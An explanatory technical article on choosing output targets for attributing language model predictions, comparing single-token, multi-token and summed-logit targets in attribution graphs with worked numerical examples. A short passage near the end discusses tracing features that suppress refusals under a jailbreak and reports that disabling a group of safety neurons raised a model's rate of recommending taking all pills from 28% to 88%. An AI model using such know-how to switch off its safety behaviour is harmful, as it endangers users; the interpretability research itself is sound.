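# Full-distribution and multi-token output targets for attributing language model predictions

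## What does an attribution explain, and what does a single-token target leave out?

A language model reads text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the vocabulary usually holds tens of thousands of them. Attribution takes the model's output on one prompt and divides the credit for it among the internal parts that produced it. Each part gets a number, positive if it pushed towards the output and negative if it pushed against it. Researchers use these numbers to guess how the model reached its prediction, then test the guess by switching parts off or changing them.

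An attribution divides a quantity computed from the model's output among the model's internal parts. This quantity is called the *output target*, and researchers must choose it before they compute the attribution. A common choice is the score of one token, either the model's top prediction or an answer the researcher knows to be right. This choice is natural and often good, but it determines in advance which parts can receive credit. The target can instead be a group of likely tokens, the whole probability distribution, or an answer several tokens long.

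### Logits, features and the attribution graph

Most current language models are transformers. At each position in the text a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. Blocks of neurons, the multi-layer perceptrons or MLPs, process what the position already holds. At the end the model takes the dot product of the final vector with one stored vector per vocabulary token, the token's unembedding vector. The result is that token's *logit*, its raw score. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities. With z(t) for the logit of token t, the probability of a token A is

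p(A) = exp z(A) / Σ exp z(t),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Single neurons make poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train an auxiliary network to re-express the MLPs' computation in *features*, units that are inactive on most inputs and often represent one recognisable concept. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs of two models with such features. The replacement was imperfect, and on an 18-layer research model, their largest set of features reproduced the original model's top token on only half of a varied set of test prompts.

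A *local replacement model* is built to study a single prompt closely. It adds back, at every layer and position, the error between the true MLP output and the output reconstructed from the features. It also freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. Its outputs match the original model's exactly, but only on that prompt. Freezing these values also makes each feature's direct effects on logits and other features' inputs linear.

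An *attribution graph* shows these direct effects, running from the prompt's tokens through the active features to *output nodes*, each of which stands for one candidate next token. Extra nodes represent the errors. The weight of an edge is the source feature's activation times a fixed connection strength, and the edges that enter a feature sum to its input. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG", a single token in its vocabulary, with probability 0.992. In the graph, that token traces back through features that promote particular letters in particular positions to the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". "National" had little influence. The team suspects that it acts mainly on attention patterns, which the method holds fixed and so cannot explain.

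With 99% of the probability on one token, there is little doubt about what to trace. Many predictions are less lopsided.

### Why the output has to become one number

The final vector of the residual stream is a sum of contributions, one from each part of the model. Once the normalisation is frozen, every logit is a sum too. A feature's contribution to the logit of token A is the dot product of A's unembedding vector and the vector the feature adds to the residual stream. The feature also contributes to the logit of every other token, so its full effect on the output is a list with one number for each token in the vocabulary.

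A list with one entry per logit is too long to rank features by. A linear attribution therefore needs a direction, which is a set of weights, one for each logit, that reduces the list to one number. The raw logit of A puts weight 1 on A and 0 on everything else, and other targets use different weights. When a target is not linear in the logits, as with a probability, researchers usually use its gradient at the model's actual output as the direction. This is accurate only for small changes in the logits.

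Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building attribution graphs. They write that researchers can use it to find the features behind any behaviour "expressible as a single next-token prediction". The library also accepts other functions of the logits as targets, such as the difference between two logits.

Five quantities built on one predicted token recur in the literature:

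- the raw logit, z(A);
- the mean-centred logit, z(A) − z̄, where z̄ is the average logit over the vocabulary;
- the logit difference, z(A) − z(B), for one chosen rival B;
- the probability, p(A);
- the log-probability, log p(A) = z(A) − log Σ exp z(t).

The first three are linear in the logits and the last two are not. Attribution graphs typically use the mean-centred logit. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) build their graphs of the Qwen-3 models by subtracting the average unembedding vector from the token's unembedding vector and tracing back from the result.

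### The constant that the softmax cancels

The reason for subtracting an average lies in the softmax. Add the same constant c to every logit. Each exponential grows by the factor exp c, in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and the factor cancels:

exp(z(A) + c) / Σ exp(z(t) + c) = exp z(A) / Σ exp z(t).

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change any probability. Logits therefore have no natural zero, and a logit of 12 or −100 is meaningful only relative to the others. A feature that adds 2 to every logit doesn't affect the model's prediction, but an attribution of the raw logit still gives it a credit of 2. The other four targets give it no credit, because the constant cancels out in each of them.

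Using the raw logit as the target can severely distort attributions in GPT-2, though the effect depends on the model and the method. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) compared several methods that score the words of a prompt. One of them, AttnLRP, starts with a number at the output and passes it backwards through the network under a conservation rule, so that the word scores add up to exactly that number. GPT-2's raw logit for the target token is around −100, and when AttnLRP started from it, the word scores had a negative sum on 99.5% of examples.

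To check the rankings, Chen and colleagues blanked out input words step by step, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. A ranking passes if the target's probability stays higher when the least relevant words are blanked out first. Random rankings passed on 49% of 300 sentences. AttnLRP passed on 99% when it started from the mean-centred logit, but on only 6% when the target was changed to the raw logit and the method kept the same. Because 6% is far below chance, the raw logit must have nearly reversed the ranking, which is worse than adding noise to it.

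Heimersheim and Nanda take a milder view in an older practical guide, *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They call the raw logit "somewhat unprincipled" for the same reason, but report that it tends to work in practice. Two points help reconcile this with the stricter view. First, they add that it helps to give the logits a mean of zero, and that TransformerLens, a widely used research library, does this by default, so much of the good experience with "raw" logits may come from centred ones. Second, they compare a model's output before and after an intervention, so any offset common to both runs subtracts out, whereas a conserving method must include the entire offset in its attributions.

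### What probability can hide

Probability is an obvious alternative target because it is what the model outputs, and adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it. But it has a different fault, which shows up most clearly in *patching* experiments. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one that changes the answer, then repeats the corrupted run with one internal activation restored to its clean value. The shift in the output measures how much that activation matters. Patching intervenes on the model, while linear attribution only reads off contributions, but both need a number to measure.

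Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested the choice of metric on a well-studied task. GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had traced this behaviour to a group of attention heads, two of which, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head), noticeably hurt the right answer. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected when its patching effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. They detected both harmful heads when they measured the logit difference between the two names, but missed head 11.10 when they measured the probability of the right name.

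In the corrupted run, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03. Since a probability cannot fall below zero, no head could lower that average by more than 0.03. The cut-off for detection was −0.027, and head 11.10 scored −0.022, so it was missed. Zhang and Nanda then tried a harsher corruption that replaced all the names with unrelated ones, which left the original answer a probability of 0.0005. With this corruption, the probability metric could not detect either harmful head, but the logit difference still could.

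The same non-linearity distorts positive effects. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. This can change where a researcher locates a behaviour. When Zhang and Nanda patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, such as one about the location of the Eiffel Tower, the effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. A researcher who measured only probability would conclude that the effect is concentrated at the last subject token.

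Log-probability can fall without limit, so it avoids the floor at zero. But once the answer is the clear favourite, further gains in confidence barely change it. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference because it removes effects that don't help the model choose between the answers. If a head raises the logits of all names equally, for example, it helps the model produce a name but not choose Mary over John, and taking the difference between the two logits cancels its effect. However, the difference can also grow when an intervention merely breaks the model. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a corrupted model often gives the wrong answer a high probability, so such an intervention will lower that probability and look like an improvement.

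### Four tokens and four features

A small example lets us compare targets on the same numbers. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Logits of 4.31, 3.80, 3.10 and 2.00 would produce these probabilities, and so would the same logits with any constant added to all four. Four features contribute to the logits, and the rest of the model contributes the remainder. The table shows what each feature adds to each logit and the credit it receives when A is the target.

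| Feature | Adds to A, B, C, D | Raw logit of A | Mean-centred logit of A | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| f2 | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| f3 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| f4 | 0, 0, 2, −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature f3 has the largest attribution to the raw logit, although it has no effect on any probability. Mean-centring the logit reduces f3's attribution to zero. It also reduces f1's attribution to 0.25, because f1 raises A's logit by 1 but the average logit by 0.75. Only f2 contributes to the logit difference between A and B, because the other features affect both logits equally.

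The credit for f1 is small largely because the vocabulary has only four tokens. With 50,000 tokens, a feature that raised just A, B and C by 1 would hardly move the average, and its mean-centred credit would be almost exactly 1, the same as f2's. In a real model, centring therefore removes the credit for features that raise every token, but not for features that raise A together with its closest competitors.

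All three columns give f4 a zero, but f4 does affect the prediction. Removing it lowers C's logit by 2 and raises D's by 2, which changes the probabilities of A, B, C and D to 0.42, 0.25, 0.02 and 0.31. D is then the second most likely token and C is very unlikely, whereas with f4, C is three times as likely as D. The target A minus B misses this change because the ratio of A to B stays at five to three. With a different rival to A, f4's score would not be zero. It would be −2 if the rival were C and +2 if it were D.

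Log-probability does give f4 a nonzero credit, but a misleading one. The gradient of log p(A) also subtracts an average of the logits, but weights it by probability. The credits for f1 to f4 are then 0.05, 0.80, 0 and −0.20, so f4 seems to work slightly against A. Yet removing f4 lowers A from 0.50 to 0.42, which means f4 helps A. Both results are correct. At the model's actual output, C has more probability than D, so a little more of f4 would add more to C than it took from D, and A would lose probability. But f4 as a whole has already taken away most of D's probability, and part of that went to A. A gradient at the actual output does not measure that larger effect. Even with the right sign, a single number for A would not show that f4 mainly moved probability from D to C.

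### What remains outside the target

First, a single-token target leaves out rival tokens. Explaining why A scored highly may not explain why A beat B. Hanna and Ameisen encountered this problem in sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which Qwen-3 14B continues with "an", on the way to "accountant". They found features for the coming noun, but only a small share of the total influence between prompt and output passed through them, even when the model chose "an" correctly. They suggest that much of the influence probably runs through features that detect that an article is due and raise "a" and "an" together. Those features behave like f1, and the features that decide between "a" and "an" behave like f2. A logit difference would separate them, but only if the researcher has already thought of the rival. Tracing from several likely tokens at once includes the rivals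 in the graph without that guess.

Some behaviours have no single right token. For "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", any two-digit number above 11 makes sense. In a joint account of attribution-graph research by five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a GPT-2 feature on this prompt that suppresses numbers below 11 and promotes larger ones. The logit of one year, say 45, would capture only a small part of that feature's effect. In this case the researcher can name the two groups of numbers in advance, and Chen and colleagues used the difference between the average valid year and the average invalid one as their target. For f4, or for any feature that rearranges tokens nobody thought to list, a target has to cover the rest of the distribution. The usual candidate is KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another.

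The answer may also continue past the next token. In the accountant sentence, the informative word is the noun after the article, and a target on the article captures that noun only to the extent that it affects the article. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the planned noun, the probability of the correct article fell in sentences that called for "an" but hardly changed in those that called for "a", the more common article. An attribution of "a" can therefore explain the model's next token but little about its choice of profession, which is what a reader would want explained. To explain that choice, the target has to include the profession's tokens.

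## How does an attribution graph trace back from several likely tokens at once?

An attribution graph can have several output nodes, one for each plausible next token. Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which their 18-layer model continues with "basketball" at a probability of 0.65. One path runs from the words "plays" and "sport" through features for sports in general, which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. Another runs from Jordan's name to features about basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". A graph with "basketball" as its only output node could contain both paths, but it wouldn't show that only the path from Jordan's name raises the logit of "basketball" relative to that of "football".

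The circuit-tracer library implements Ameisen and colleagues' procedure for open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the library and a website where users can explore graphs without writing code.

### Which tokens get an output node

The library runs the model on the prompt and ranks the next tokens by probability. It takes tokens from the top of the list until their probabilities add up to 0.95, or until it has ten tokens, whichever comes first. Each of these tokens becomes an output node. In the four-token example, the top three probabilities, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15, add up to exactly 0.95, so only A, B and C become output nodes.

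In Hanna and Ameisen's graphs of the Qwen-3 models, the output tokens generally covered 95% of the probability before reaching the limit of ten. The limit leaves out much of the probability when a prediction is spread over many tokens. After "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", a model that split its probability equally among the 88 two-digit numbers above 11 would have only 11% of it in the ten output nodes.

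Both numbers are defaults that users can change. Since version 0.4.0, users can also specify which tokens to use, according to *Releases*, the release notes from Decode Research, which now maintains the library.

### The edges into an output node

Each output node needs a vector that turns the model's final residual stream into one number. For a token k, Hanna and Ameisen use the mean-centred direction

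v(k) = u(k) − ū,

where u(k) is the token's unembedding vector and ū is the average over the vocabulary. Each output node thus stands for a mean-centred logit, not a raw one.

To find the edges, the library places v(k) at the end of the residual stream and runs a backward pass, the same operation that computes gradients in training. The pass gives the rate at which the mean-centred logit would change with each earlier activation. The library treats the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation factors as constants, so the gradient cannot pass through other features as it would in an ordinary backward pass. The result therefore includes only each feature's direct effect on the logit.

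Direct effects can pass between positions in the text through the frozen attention heads, so a feature active on an early word of the prompt can have an edge straight to an output node at the end.

The weight of the edge from a feature s to the output node k is

edge(s → k) = a(s) · d(s)ᵀ J v(k).

Here a(s) is the feature's activation, and d(s) is its decoder vector, which the feature adds to the residual stream for each unit of activation. J is the matrix of frozen derivatives that the backward pass applies to v(k). In Ameisen and colleagues' models, a feature can write to the MLP outputs of several layers, so the formula sums one such term for each layer. For a prompt token, the token's embedding replaces a(s) · d(s), and for an error node, the error vector replaces it.

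The library runs one backward pass for each output node, which gives all the edges into that node. It then does the same for features. A feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to in the residual stream. The library places this vector at the input of the feature's layer and runs a backward pass from there to get the edges into that feature. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to diffusion models, notes that the sum of the edges into a feature leaves out a constant part of its input, which comes from the model's biases.

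The result is a large table of direct effects, with one row for each target node and one column for each source. A, B and C have separate rows. *ADAG* (2026) instead adds the top logits together before tracing back, which would combine A, B and C into a single row.

### From several rows to one ranking

The table is far too large to read, so researchers still need a single ranking by importance. Ameisen and colleagues obtain it in four steps.

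1. Replace every edge weight by its absolute value.
2. Divide each row by its total, so that the weights entering any node sum to one. Each entry is now the share of a node's input that comes from one source.
3. Add up the shares along all indirect paths.
4. Weight each output node by its token's probability and sum over the output nodes.

The third step has a compact formula. Call the normalised table W. An entry of W is the share that one node contributes directly to another. An entry of W² is the share that arrives through exactly one intermediate node, an entry of W³ the share that arrives through two, and so on. The total over all paths is

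R = W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. Edges only run forwards through the model, so there are no loops and the series ends after a finite number of terms. The influence of a node s is then

influence(s) = Σ p(k) R(k, s),

where the sum runs over the output nodes.

The formula also describes a random walk. The walk starts at an output node, chosen according to the tokens' probabilities. At each step, it moves back to one of the nodes that feed the current one, choosing each with a probability equal to its share. It ends at a prompt token or an error node, because these have no inputs. A feature's influence is the probability that the walk passes through it. If the output nodes cover only 95% of the probability, the walk has a 5% chance of never starting, so no feature can have an influence above 0.95.

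Taking absolute values stops opposite effects from cancelling. The features about basketball raise one logit and lower another, and both effects count towards their influence. Influence therefore has no sign. A high value means a feature matters for the likely tokens, but a researcher has to look at the individual edges to see which logits it raises. Two inputs that almost cancel, say +10 and −9, also receive large shares, although they add up to only +1.

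### The arithmetic for four features

In the example, f1 has the same mean-centred edge of 0.25 to each output node because it raises A, B and C equally. Features f2 and f4 leave the average logit unchanged, so their edges equal what they add to each token's logit. For simplicity, the example assumes that these four features are the only inputs to the output nodes. In a real graph, the prompt's tokens and the error nodes would also have shares.

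| Feature | Edges to A, B, C | Shares of A, B, C | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.200, 0.200, 0.111 | 0.177 |
| f2 | 1, −1, 0 | 0.800, 0.800, 0 | 0.640 |
| f3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| f4 | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0.889 | 0.133 |

The absolute weights into A sum to 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, which gives f1 a share of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 and f2 a share of 0.8. B has the same shares, because the sign of f2's edge no longer counts. The weights into C sum to 0.25 + 2 = 2.25, so f1 has a share of 0.111 and f4 a share of 0.889. Weighting by probability then gives

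- f1: 0.50 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.111 = 0.177
- f2: 0.50 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.640
- f3: 0
- f4: 0.50 × 0 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.889 = 0.133

The influence of these features comes only from their direct edges to the output nodes. Suppose an earlier feature, g, has no direct edges to the output nodes but supplies half of the absolute input to f2 and a quarter of the input to f4. Its influence is 0.5 × 0.640 + 0.25 × 0.133 = 0.353. This ranks g above f1, even though g affects the prediction only through other features.

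Feature f4 had no credit when the target was A's mean-centred logit. It appears now because C has an output node, and the graph shows that it promotes C. But f4 also subtracts 2 from D's logit, which the graph doesn't show because D has no output node.

Mean-centring also affects this ranking. With raw logits, f3 would have an edge of 2 to each output node and would account for half of the input to A and to B. The influences of f1 to f4 would be 0.23, 0.20, 0.46 and 0.06. Feature f3 would rank first even though it changes no probability, and it would lower the other features' influences because the shares in each row must sum to one.

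Influence is still only a rough guide to how much a feature changes the prediction. In the example, f1 ranks above f4, but removing f1 would shift only 7.5 percentage points of probability between tokens, while removing f4 would shift 26. The omission of D explains part of this mismatch, and normalisation explains more. Without normalisation, f4 would rank above f1, with a score of 0.15 × 2 = 0.30 against 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.24. Because normalisation makes each row sum to one, no feature can get more than 0.15 from C, however strongly it drives C's logit. On real prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that influence predicts the effect of switching a feature off better than direct edge weights do.

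### What pruning removes

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it by first removing nodes and then removing edges between the remaining nodes.

The procedure sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the fewest top-ranked nodes that together hold at least 80% of the summed influence. It then scores each edge by multiplying the edge's share of its target's input by the target's influence, or by the token's probability if the target is an output node. It keeps the highest-scoring edges until they hold 98% of the total score. These settings typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, but often still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

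Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. Hanna and colleagues' documentation for version 0.5.0 of the library also lists 0.8 and 0.98 as the defaults, but some users choose a different edge threshold. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), for example, uses 95%.

A path through five features adds to the influence of all five, so summing influence over features counts the same flow several times. The 80% figure therefore does not mean that the remaining features explain 80% of the output. Ameisen and colleagues say that the thresholds can be read only very roughly as a percentage of influence on the logits.

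Pruning can also undo part of the benefit of adding output nodes. In the example, f2 holds 67% of the summed influence, f1 19% and f4 14%. Together f2 and f1 pass the default threshold of 80%, so pruning removes f4. The output node for C stays, but its only remaining input is f1. When the procedure normalises the rows again to score the edges, f1's share of the input to C rises from 0.111 to 1. Before pruning, the edge from f1 to C was the weakest of six, with a score of 0.017. Its score is now 0.15, the third highest of five, and the procedure keeps it.

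A reader of this pruned graph would think that C is likely because of f1, although f4 contributed eight times as much as f1 to C's input. Real output nodes have many more inputs, so the distortion will rarely be this large. But features that matter only to an unlikely token start with low influence, so pruning is likely to remove them first. Raising the node threshold to 0.9 would keep f4 in this example. A researcher who wants to explain the third or fourth most likely token should probably raise the threshold before drawing conclusions from the graph.

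### What extra output nodes cost

Each output node adds one backward pass. This adds little computation, because the library also runs a backward pass for every feature it traces back from, by default at most 7,500. Going from one output node to ten adds nine passes to about 7,500, or roughly 0.1%. The library runs up to 256 passes at a time, so ten output nodes fit into a single batch. With these limits, Hanna and Ameisen needed between a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model.

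The number of active features grows with the length of the prompt, which is why graphs take so much computation. The 18-layer model has around a hundred active features for each token. Images can add far more. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced a 34-layer model that represents an image as 256 tokens. They allowed 48 active features per token in each layer, so a single image can add almost 418,000 features.

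Because of the limit of 7,500, the output nodes also affect which features are traced. The most influential features aren't known in advance, so the library estimates influence from the edges it has found so far, traces back from the highest-ranked features, and then updates the estimate. Each estimate depends on the tokens' probabilities, so on a long prompt, a feature that influences only an unlikely token may never be traced. Raising the pruning threshold afterwards will not bring it back.

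### When one token holds more than 95%

If the top token has a probability above 0.95, as "DAG" did in the acronym example, the graph has one output node. The target is that token's mean-centred logit, which is the usual single-token target. The token's probability scales every influence equally, so it changes neither the ranking nor the pruning. If A had a probability of 0.96 and the features' edges stayed the same, the influences of f1 to f4 would be 0.192, 0.768, 0 and 0, and f4 would disappear again.

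The change from several output nodes to one is less abrupt than the rule suggests. Suppose A had a probability of 0.94 and C, now the second most likely token, had 0.03. C would get an output node, but f4's influence would be only 0.03 × 0.889 = 0.027, less than 3% of the total. At the default threshold, pruning would remove f4 and leave f2 and f1, the same two features as in a graph of A alone.

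## How does the choice of token set change what is found?

The circuit-tracer library's default rule determines which tokens to include and whether to trace back from them separately or together. Studies that make these choices differently can find different features on the same prompt.

### A lower threshold

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, used a smaller token set to study agents that remember facts about a user between conversations. Such an agent extracts facts from a conversation (the write stage), decides whether to add a fact, update or delete a stored one, or leave it unchanged (manage), and answers questions from what it has stored (read). Mao and colleagues traced each stage in Qwen-3 models from the most likely tokens that together held 80% of the probability, up to five tokens.

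In the four-token example, A and B together hold exactly 80%, so this rule would give C no output node. The influences of f1 and f2 would be 0.16 and 0.64, and f4's would fall from 0.133 to zero.

The prompts end partway through a structured answer, where the first content word should come next. Mao and colleagues also discarded prompts whose top prediction was a quotation mark or a brace. This keeps punctuation from ranking first in the token set, but it limits the findings to prompts where a content word ranked first.

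Mao and colleagues tested the circuits by switching off ten features and measuring the change in only the top token's probability. A feature that promoted only the second or third token could therefore enter a circuit and then seem useless in the test. In the smallest model, the effects of switching off circuit features and random features differed by 0.259 for the manage stage, but by only 0.004 for write and 0.012 for read. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can route memories before they can reliably extract or use them.

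The target may explain part of this difference. The manage stage has four possible answers, whereas an extracted fact can continue with almost any word. If the small model spread its probability over many words, five tokens would cover little of it, and the top token's probability could not fall much. In a second memory system, where the write stage produces keywords and tags instead of sentences, Mao and colleagues did find a sizeable effect in the smallest model, which is consistent with this explanation. They suggest that constraints on the output affect when a circuit becomes detectable.

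### Adding the logits together

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace back from several tokens at once, using the model's own MLP neurons instead of learned features. On a grammar benchmark where each prompt has a right and a wrong verb form, such as "are" and "is", their target is the difference between the two forms' logits. For questions without such pairs, the target is the sum of the five highest logits. They cite Ameisen and colleagues for this sum, whose own graphs, however, have a separate node for each token. A neuron enters the circuit if its credit is at least 0.5% of the sum. *ADAG*, by the same team, uses the same target and cutoff.

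A sum needs only one backward pass and gives each neuron one signed number, but a neuron's effects on different tokens can cancel out in the sum. The table compares separate output nodes for A, B and C with two versions of the sum.

| Feature | Influence, separate nodes | Credit, mean-centred sum | Credit, raw sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.177 | 0.75 | 3 |
| f2 | 0.640 | 0 | 0 |
| f3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
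| f4 | 0.133 | 2 | 2 |

Feature f2 raises A by 1 and lowers B by 1, so its credit for the sum is zero, although it was the most influential of the four with separate nodes. The sum measures how far a feature raises the whole set relative to the rest of the vocabulary, and f2 only moves probability within the set. Here the rest of the vocabulary is just D, so the mean-centred logits of A, B and C sum to the negative of D's. Feature f4 therefore ranks first, because it lowers D by 2.

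Both Arora and colleagues and *ADAG* sum raw logits, so the problem of the arbitrary constant returns. Feature f3 gets the most credit even though it changes no probability. Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons by hand because they were always active and appeared in the circuits for every dataset. Some of these neurons may behave like f3, but constant activity alone isn't enough to show that.

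The constant also affects the cutoff. In the example, the raw logits of A, B and C add up to 11.21, so the cutoff is 0.056 and f1, f3 and f4 all pass. Adding 200 to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged but raise the sum to 611.21 and the cutoff to 3.06. Only f3 would then pass. Mean-centring the target solves both problems but still leaves out f2.

The sum also gives every token the same weight. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%, according to *ADAG*. The library's default rule would trace "Austin" alone. In a sum of five logits, "Texas", "The", "Oklahoma" and "Dallas" each count as much as "Austin", though those four together have only about 3% of the probability. A neuron that raised "Austin", "Texas" and "Dallas" equally would get three times the credit of one that raised only "Austin" by the same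 amount.

### What per-token profiles restore

After tracing, *ADAG* calculates an attribution profile of two lists for each neuron in the circuit. The first list shows how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second shows how much the neuron contributed to each of the top five logits. For f2, the second list would be (1, −1, 0), meaning that f2 favours A over B.

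However, *ADAG* calculates profiles only for neurons that pass the cutoff, and f2 would not pass. Profiles therefore restore detail for neurons whose effects partly cancel, but not for neurons already removed because their summed effect was too small. Using many prompts may reduce this loss, since a neuron whose effects cancel on one prompt can pass the cutoff on another with different likely tokens, but its profile for the first prompt would still be missing.

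*ADAG* uses the profiles to group neurons with similar roles. It measures similarity by the angle between profiles and treats opposite directions as having no similarity, so a neuron with the profile (1, −1, 0) should not share a group with one whose profile is (−1, 1, 0). With 64 groups, 0.0% of the pairs within a group had opposite effects on every token, compared with 10.3% for a standard clustering method. These percentages measure cancellation between neurons and do not measure how many neurons the sum removed. Comparing raw logits by angle can also miss differences between neurons. The output profiles of f1 and f3 are (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2), which point in the same direction, although only f1 changes the prediction.

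Some neurons that decide between likely answers still get credit after their effects on those answers are summed. In an example from *ADAG*, Llama should answer "Atlanta" to a question about a city in Georgia but prefers "Georgia", by about 63% to 34%. Switching off a group of neurons labelled "capital city first token" raised "Georgia" to 96.5% and pushed "Atlanta" out of the top five. Switching off another group, "state name bias", put "Atlanta" ahead by 44% to 34%. By changing a single neuron's activation, Arora and colleagues could also flip the top answer from the capital to the state on most of their questions. A neuron gets no credit only if its effects almost exactly cancel, but partial cancellation still lowers its rank. It seems that no one has measured how many neurons in a real model are missed this way.

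It is less clear whether the cutoff keeps neurons that lower the logits of likely tokens. As Arora and colleagues write it, the cutoff keeps only neurons with a positive total, so it should remove any neuron that lowers the top five logits overall. Yet *ADAG* reports groups of neurons that suppress answers. Switching off one of them, "not[southern capitals]", raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%. Either the software compares absolute values with the cutoff, or these neurons had positive totals on some of the prompts.

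### Choosing tokens and directions by hand

According to the documentation from Hanna and colleagues, circuit-tracer accepts chosen tokens, logit differences and directions as targets. A direction can be any weighted combination of unembedding vectors.

To find out why A scored higher than B, a researcher can trace from the direction u(A) − u(B). This trace credits only f2, the one feature that the mean-centred sum missed, so it misses the two features that the sum found.

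The sum and difference of two tokens together contain the same information as separate nodes for each token. The mean-centred credits of f1 and f2 are 0.5 and 0 for A + B, and 0 and 2 for A − B. Half the sum of these credits gives the credits for A, 0.25 and 1, and half the difference gives those for B, 0.25 and −1. Information is lost only when a researcher traces one combination and treats it as an account of both tokens.

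### When the set covers too little

A limit on the number of tokens matters most when the prediction is spread out. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2 2B, a small open model, the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Its five most likely tokens were "Austin" at 44.1%, "not" at 7.7%, "the" at 5.3%, "Texas" at 4.1% and "Fort" at 3.6%. Mao and colleagues' limit of five would stop the selection there, at a total of 64.8%. None of the next five tokens can be more likely than "Fort", so the default limit of ten would stop it at 83% or less, well short of 95%.

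The simplest fix is to raise the limit, which adds little computation. On this prompt each added token would have a probability of at most 0.036, so the researcher should raise the pruning threshold too.

If the likely tokens form a natural group, such as the valid end years for a war, one direction that averages over the group works better than dozens of nodes. Like the sum, however, it cannot show why one year is more likely than another. The low coverage on the Dallas prompt comes from measured probabilities, but only comparing graphs could show whether the missing tokens would change the main paths.

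### Several spellings of one answer

Different tokens can stand for the same answer. On the Georgia question in *ADAG*, the five most likely tokens include both "Georgia" and "GA". After the team switched off the "capital city first token" group, the top five included "Georgia", "GA" and "Ga".

These duplicates take places that other answers could have filled, and they inflate credit in an unweighted sum. A neuron that adds 1 to the raw logits of all three spellings gets a credit of 3, while a neuron that adds 1 to the raw logit of "Atlanta" gets 1. Probability weights largely prevent this inflation when the output nodes are separate, because "GA" has a probability of less than 1%.

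The remedy is to treat the spellings as a single answer. Their combined score is

log(exp z(Georgia) + exp z(GA)),

which equals the logarithm of their combined probability plus a term that depends on all the logits. Its gradient weights each spelling by its share of the group's probability. With "Georgia" at 62.9% and "GA" at 0.7%, the weights are about 0.99 and 0.01. A researcher can therefore give the library the direction 0.99 u(Georgia) + 0.01 u(GA) − ū and give the node a weight of 63.6%. That the duplicates occur is an observation, but their effect on credit follows from the arithmetic alone.

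### Unlikely tokens that matter

Sometimes the token of interest is one the model almost never produces. Suppose a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's safety training, cuts the probability of the first word of a refusal to 0.1%. A set of likely tokens would leave this word out, so the graph would not show which features suppressed it.

In the example, D represents the refusal. The output node added for D has edges of −0.75 from f1 and −2 from f4. If the node is weighted by D's probability, 0.05, f4's influence rises only from 0.133 to 0.170. Features f2 and f1 then account for 83% of the total influence, so pruning at the default threshold of 80% still removes f4.

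A rare token therefore needs its own graph, or at least a larger weight. In a graph of D alone, f4 has 73% of the influence and f1 has 27%, and both survive pruning. One can also trace the first word of the harmful answer minus the first word of the refusal. With A as the harmful answer, the credits for f1 to f4 are 1, 1, 0 and 2, so f4 ranks first.

One experiment in *ADAG* shows that tracing from a set of likely tokens can still find safety-related neurons. In the prompt, a user in a hurry asks which of five leftover pills to take, and Llama sometimes recommends taking all five. *ADAG* traced more than a hundred variants of this prompt, with harmful-answer rates from 0% to 88.5%, and found a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect". Switching off this group on the original prompt raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, though about a fifth of the answers also became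 incoherent.

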